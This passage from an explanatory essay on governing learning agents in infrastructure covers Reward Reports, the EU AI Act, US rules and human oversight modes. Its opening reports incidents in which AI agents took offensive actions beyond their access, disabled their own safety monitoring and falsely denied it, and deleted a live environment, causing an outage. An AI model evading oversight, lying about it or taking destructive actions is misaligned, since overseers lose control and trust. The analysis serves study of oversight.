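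Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This addresses the models' excessive access, regardless of why they misbehaved. Anthropic partly attributes the misbehavior to motivated reasoning, but the connection to particular rewards remains an inference.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than incidents it disclosed earlier in the year, which happened during cybersecurity exercises. Mistaking real systems for simulated ones can't be the whole explanation for the models' behaviour in those exercises. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, each Claude model acted alone and did not try to hide evidence. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary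 use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken it, and that one then falsely denied doing so. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the agents were doing internal coding work and that OpenAI did not rank the cases among its most severe.

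An ambiguous instruction could explain why an agent switched off a monitor, but it would hardly explain why one denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but conceded that it had no satisfying explanation. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) also treats the cause as unknown. Training that rewards finished tasks could produce such persistence, but nobody has shown that it did here. The access problem is clearer, because the agents could change the system meant to monitor them.

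In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to a cloud service in December 2025. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon disputes that the incident had anything to do with AI and says the cause was user error. It said that an employee's role had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region.

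These accounts are compatible. The permissions made the deletion possible, and Amazon is right that they were a human mistake. But they do not explain why the agent chose to delete the environment, and neither account gives evidence that training rewards influenced that choice. Consistent with its diagnosis, Amazon made review by a second person mandatory for access to live systems.

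## Reward Reports and the rules for AI in infrastructure

Amazon introduced its second-person review only after the interruption to its service. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue that the designers of a learning system should record their decisions in a *Reward Report* before the system starts work and keep revising the report while it runs. They write that the main risks of ordinary machine learning lie in a model's outputs, while those of reinforcement learning come from how people specify the task: what the agent observes, what it may do and what earns reward. No law requires a Reward Report, although the European Union's AI Act calls for some of the same information.

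### Four design choices and their risks

Designers must choose the agent's *horizon*, meaning how far ahead it plans and how much of the world it takes into account. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign if its horizon is too short, or drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for a crowded junction miles ahead if its horizon is too long. In an electricity grid, a longer horizon would let an agent plan for seasonal temperatures and the charging of electric cars. But an agent that plans charging a day ahead needs data on when people will be at home. A longer horizon can therefore move information between people and organisations that would not normally share it, a risk the paper calls "inappropriate flow".

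The choice of *reward* brings the risk of reward hacking. Designers can check for this with an ablation study, removing one term of the reward at a time to see how the agent's behaviour changes. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues also want designers to measure things that the reward leaves out. They expect reinforcement learning to cut the cost of electricity more readily than it makes the supply resilient. That is plausible, because savings show up every hour, while the benefit of spare capacity shows up only in a rare storm.

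Designers also decide which information to leave out. A car at a four-way stop might use only its distance from other vehicles and ignore pedestrians' eyes, drivers' hand signals and horns. If one company's fleet came to dominate a city, the city might have to adapt its streets to what those cars could sense. The paper compares this to the way pedestrians gave up the streets to cars and became "jaywalkers". It calls the risk "regulatory capture", a term that normally describes a regulator serving the industry it supervises. Leaving out information can be good engineering, as it was when BCOOLER's team cut the number of inputs, but it is dangerous when the information is about people whom the agent affects.

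The last choice concerns *several agents* that learn in the same environment. Goodhart's Law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people or agents act on it. Suppose 10,000 home batteries each learn that electricity is cheapest at two in the morning. If each draws 5 kilowatts at that time, together they add 50 megawatts of demand and create a new peak, a problem that testing a single battery would not reveal.

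The paper's main energy example is the 2016 South Australian blackout. Bad weather and low wind farm output left the state short of power. The grid automatically drew more from neighbouring Victoria, overloading the link between the two states and cutting South Australia off. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues trace the failure to market participants who behaved differently from what the system's designers had assumed. No learning agent was to blame, so the blackout is evidence about automatic systems built on wrong assumptions rather than about reinforcement learning. It also shows why testing each part of a grid separately isn't enough.

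### A report on an imaginary traffic controller

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by much the same team, sets out a template and fills it in for several systems. One is an imaginary controller for a freeway exit in Oakland, California. It sends lane and acceleration advice to automated cars that subscribe to it, and each car keeps control of its own movements. Unlike the controllers in the Interstate 24 test that Jang and colleagues describe, it never ran on a road.

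| Part of the report | What it records | Entry for the imaginary controller |
|---|---|---|
| System details | who runs the system and since when | California's transport department, Caltrans, from 1 January 2021 |
| Optimization intent | the goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, known failures | reduce stop-and-go waves; also watch congestion and vehicles per hour |
| Institutional interface | who is affected and how they can object | Oakland and Berkeley can contest the results every six weeks |
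| Implementation | reward formula, sensors, algorithm, data | neural network, retrained at least every six weeks |
| Evaluation | tests and how far to trust them | simulated ring road, then simulated freeway |
| System maintenance | review dates, events that prompt a review, log of changes | collisions and near misses prompt a review |

The published reward is

r = v* − |v* − v| − 0.1 Σ max(1 − h, 0)

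where v is the speed of traffic, v* is the target of 25 metres per second, and h is a controlled car's gap to the vehicle ahead, in seconds. The sum covers all the controlled cars. A collision ends the simulated run, so the agent loses any reward it would have earned afterwards.

Anyone who reads the report can check which behaviour this formula rewards. At the target speed, a gap of half a second is 12.5 metres. If ten controlled cars follow that closely, the penalty is 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as for traffic moving half a metre per second too slowly. The agent would therefore gain by letting ten cars tailgate if this raised the speed of traffic by more than half a metre per second, unless collisions in the simulator were likely enough to outweigh the gain. Nobody outside Yokogawa can make this calculation for the agent in Yokkaichi, because the company has not published its reward.

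Readers can also catch simpler mistakes. The example gives a total of 1,800 steps for a one-hour simulation with 0.2-second steps, but the correct total is 18,000.

### Ten weeks of diesel trucks

The template's most distinctive part is the changelog. *Model cards*, an earlier kind of documentation, describe a trained model at one moment. A Reward Report also records what people later learned about the system and how they responded. The imaginary controller's log runs for eight months:

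| Date | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2020 | the system worked in simulation | wrote the first report |
| 1 January 2021 | | put the system on the road and agreed to meet every six weeks |
| 14 February | it did worse than the simulator predicted | lengthened the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres and retrained |
| 1 April | it was holding back diesel vehicles | began to measure diesel traffic, but left the reward alone |
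| 15 May | diesel traffic at the exit had fallen sharply | made no substantial change |
| 12 June | residents nearby complained of diesel vehicles, noise and fumes | set up a task force |

The diesel vehicles had moved to residential streets in Emeryville, a neighbouring city. This is an error of scope in Pan and colleagues' terms for flawed rewards, because the controller measured traffic only near the exit. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues would also call it *exogenous feedback*, in which the world outside the agent's model changes in response to the agent.

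The record helped officials work out what had happened, but it didn't make them act. Ten weeks passed between the first diesel entry and the emergency meeting, and the task force then had two more regular meetings to recommend a solution. By May, officials had the right measurement, but fewer diesel vehicles at the exit also meant less diesel congestion there, which could have looked like an improvement. The report allowed for a review after a "significant" shift in such a measure, but it set no numerical threshold in advance. A rule such as "review the controller if diesel traffic falls by 20 percent" might have led to an earlier emergency meeting.

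Emeryville was also not represented at the meetings held every six weeks. Its residents had to complain to Berkeley and Oakland, the two cities with a right to contest the results. Designers can list only the affected people they think of, and in this case they left out the people who were harmed.

### Who has written one

The other worked examples in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* cover Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, the film recommendation site MovieLens and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. The researchers wrote these reports themselves, with help from Meta's team on BlenderBot. They also opened a public collection to which others can contribute. No infrastructure operator appears to have adopted the practice.

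Outsiders can fill in some of a Reward Report, but the most useful entries depend on the company's cooperation. The BlenderBot report, for example, explains how users' ratings feed into later training, but its answer to the template's question about how often the model will be retrained is only that the team hasn't made this public.

Companies have a legal reason to be wary of writing Reward Reports. To win a negligence case, an injured person usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues see the reports as helpful here because they could serve as "design receipts" that link a harm to a decision. A company's lawyers could see that as a reason not to write one. Keeping good records and acting on them might help a company defend itself, but a company that recorded the diesel problem in April and waited until June to act would have documented its own delay.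 Few companies are therefore likely to adopt the reports voluntarily, and Gilbert, Dean and colleagues hoped that regulators would eventually make such reports part of a certification procedure.

### What counts as a safety component in the EU

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding and puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes safety components as those whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt operations.

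It isn't obvious which learning agents this includes. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components as systems, such as water-pressure monitors, that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without. A shield that blocks dangerous switching actions on a grid fits this description well, but an agent that adjusts coagulant doses to save money fits it poorly, even though a wrong dose could make a town's residents ill. Under this description alone, the law could cover a shield but not the agent whose actions it blocks, which would be odd. The Act's general definition is wider and includes components whose failure endangers health, so the dosing agent could still qualify.

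Chemical plants are not on the list of infrastructure. EU product-safety law may still apply to some of their equipment.

### Oversight and retraining under the AI Act

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and bring it to a safe stop. The Act does not require a person to approve each action in a power or water system. Sharma and Pursiainen note that it permits fully automated operation and that suitable oversight can include built-in limits the system can't override. An arrangement like BCOOLER's could therefore comply.

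Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs shape the data the system later learns from. The imaginary traffic controller, for example, pushed diesel vehicles away from the exit, so fresh data from the exit would contain fewer of them. A controller retrained on that data would have less chance to learn how to treat them properly. Its Reward Report nevertheless recorded no known problem with sampling bias.

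The provider must assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before selling it or putting it into service, and must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance, or if it alters the system's purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

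Under these rules, planned retraining every six weeks would probably not require a new assessment, while an unplanned change to the reward might. An agent that learns continuously is a harder case, because nobody can describe in advance exactly what it will learn. A provider could instead specify limits on how the policy may change, such as a range of doses and a minimum water quality. It is unclear how much detail would satisfy a regulator.

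The technical documentation must also explain what the system is designed to optimise for. This documentation covers much of what a Reward Report would contain, but providers prepare it for the authorities. Critical-infrastructure systems go into national registers instead of the EU's public database, and the Act exempts them from its assessment of effects on fundamental rights. There are good security reasons to keep details of a power grid private, but the residents of a place like Emeryville would know no more than before.

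The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 have postponed this to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure. The duties will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, which gives operators an incentive to install agents early and describe later changes as minor.

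### Advice and binding rules in the United States

In December 2025, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, with partners in several other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes. The voluntary guidance advises operators to learn how AI can fail, consider whether they need it for the task, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes in place.

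International standards on the subject are also voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, but they are often more precise. Sharma and Pursiainen discuss two from 2024. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers the use of non-AI safety functions, much like the interlocks at Yokkaichi, around equipment that AI controls. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers whether people can observe a system, take control from it in time and verify that they can do so.

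The binding American rules mostly concern results and staff, and they apply whether or not a utility uses AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid require operators to prepare for the loss of components, as in the N-1 rule, and to staff control rooms with certified people. A utility that handed switching decisions to an agent would still be responsible for meeting these standards.

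Federal drinking-water rules limit how cloudy filtered water may be. At plants with conventional filtration, at least 95 percent of each month's readings must be no higher than 0.3 units, and none may exceed 1. These limits apply however the utility chooses its chemical doses. An agent that minimises cost within them could use the whole allowance, which at six readings a day is nine readings above 0.3 units in a 30-day month. A careful human operator would normally keep those nine readings as a margin for accidents, but an agent will do so only if someone sets it a stricter limit.

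In *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than people can safeguard against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also expect AI to gradually displace workers, which would leave fewer opportunities to intervene or go back. They want protective measures now, before it becomes too expensive to change course. The comparison supports acting early on security, but it doesn't settle how much an agent should be allowed to do.

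### Four ways to divide control

Sharma and Pursiainen answer that question by distinguishing four modes of oversight. The last column of the table matches these modes with systems from earlier cases.

| Mode | Role of people | Suggested use | Similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | no routine part in decisions | balancing electrical load within milliseconds | plasma control on TCV |
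| Human on the loop | watch, and take over if necessary | steady operation, predictive maintenance | BCOOLER |
| Human in the loop | approve each action before it happens | restoring service after a failure | Google's cooling advice in 2016 |
| Human in command | set goals, limits and rules for escalation | crises and disaster recovery | operators who set the range of coagulant doses |

One plant can use several modes at once. Drayton Valley's water plant combines human command with human-on-the-loop supervision.

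The criteria conflict when a decision is both urgent and dangerous. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend human approval where errors may cause major harm, but full automation where people are too slow to act. Stopping a cascade of failures on a grid fits both cases, and they recommend full automation for it, provided the system's design and safeguards assure its safety. Ordinary protection equipment can meet that condition, but neither tests nor shields have yet provided the same assurance for a neural network on a real grid.

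Their recommendation to put people in command during crises is also less secure than it looks. They argue that AI may fail in situations unlike its training, but acknowledge that stress, overload and bias worsen human judgement at such times. They therefore recommend simulation-based training and exercises. The paper is short and conceptual, and does not test whether any of the four modes leads to fewer accidents.

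### When approval becomes a formality

The objection to approval of each action, which sounds like the safest of the four modes, is that it adds little when actions are frequent. BCOOLER made 2,016 decisions a week. Suppose one in 1,000 would have been harmful, and that a reviewer would have caught half of the harmful ones but wrongly rejected 1 percent of the good ones. In a typical week, the reviewer would have rejected about 20 good actions and one bad one. After being wrong that often, the reviewer would probably have stopped rejecting actions.

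Explanations don't necessarily help people catch an AI's mistakes. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues cite a study of treatment decisions in which doctors were more likely to accept an incorrect recommendation when it came with a paragraph of reasoning. Sharma and Pursiainen also warn that constant alerts can overload operators and delay their responses. If an operator approves an action without checking it properly, the approval can do harm, because everyone else assumes that a person has checked it.

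The objection is much weaker for rare decisions. A grid operator who has half an hour to consider one change to the topology can simulate it, ask a colleague about it and reject it. Amazon's second reviewer has a similar advantage when an agent proposes to delete a live system, provided such requests are infrequent.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that, instead of approving actions, people can set limits beforehand and review the results afterwards, as BCOOLER's engineers did with their 83 limits and their comparison of alternating days. This uses human judgement where there is time for it, and a review can reveal slow harms that no single action would. But limits cover only the dangers that people foresaw, and a review comes after the harm has begun. If reviews are six weeks apart, a problem that starts at a random time will continue for an average of three weeks before the next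 review.

The timing of reviews should therefore depend on how quickly harm builds up and whether it can be undone. Weekly reviews may be enough to catch wasted energy. If a water filter clogs over three weeks, checking the pressure across it daily would leave time to correct the coagulant dose. Only automatic limits can act quickly enough for plasma.

People can also approve policies instead of actions. An agent that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 actions a year, but if its engineers retrain it every six weeks, they produce only eight or nine new policies. A reviewer could spend days on each one, run it on known problems, compare it with the previous version and refuse to install it. The reviewer could also approve any change to the reward or the limits and record the reasons in a Reward Report.

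This works only if there is a fixed policy to approve. BCOOLER retrained every day, and RL Core's newer product learns continuously. Engineers could train a separate copy of such an agent and install it only after a review, but the agent would then adapt more slowly to a storm or an ageing pump.
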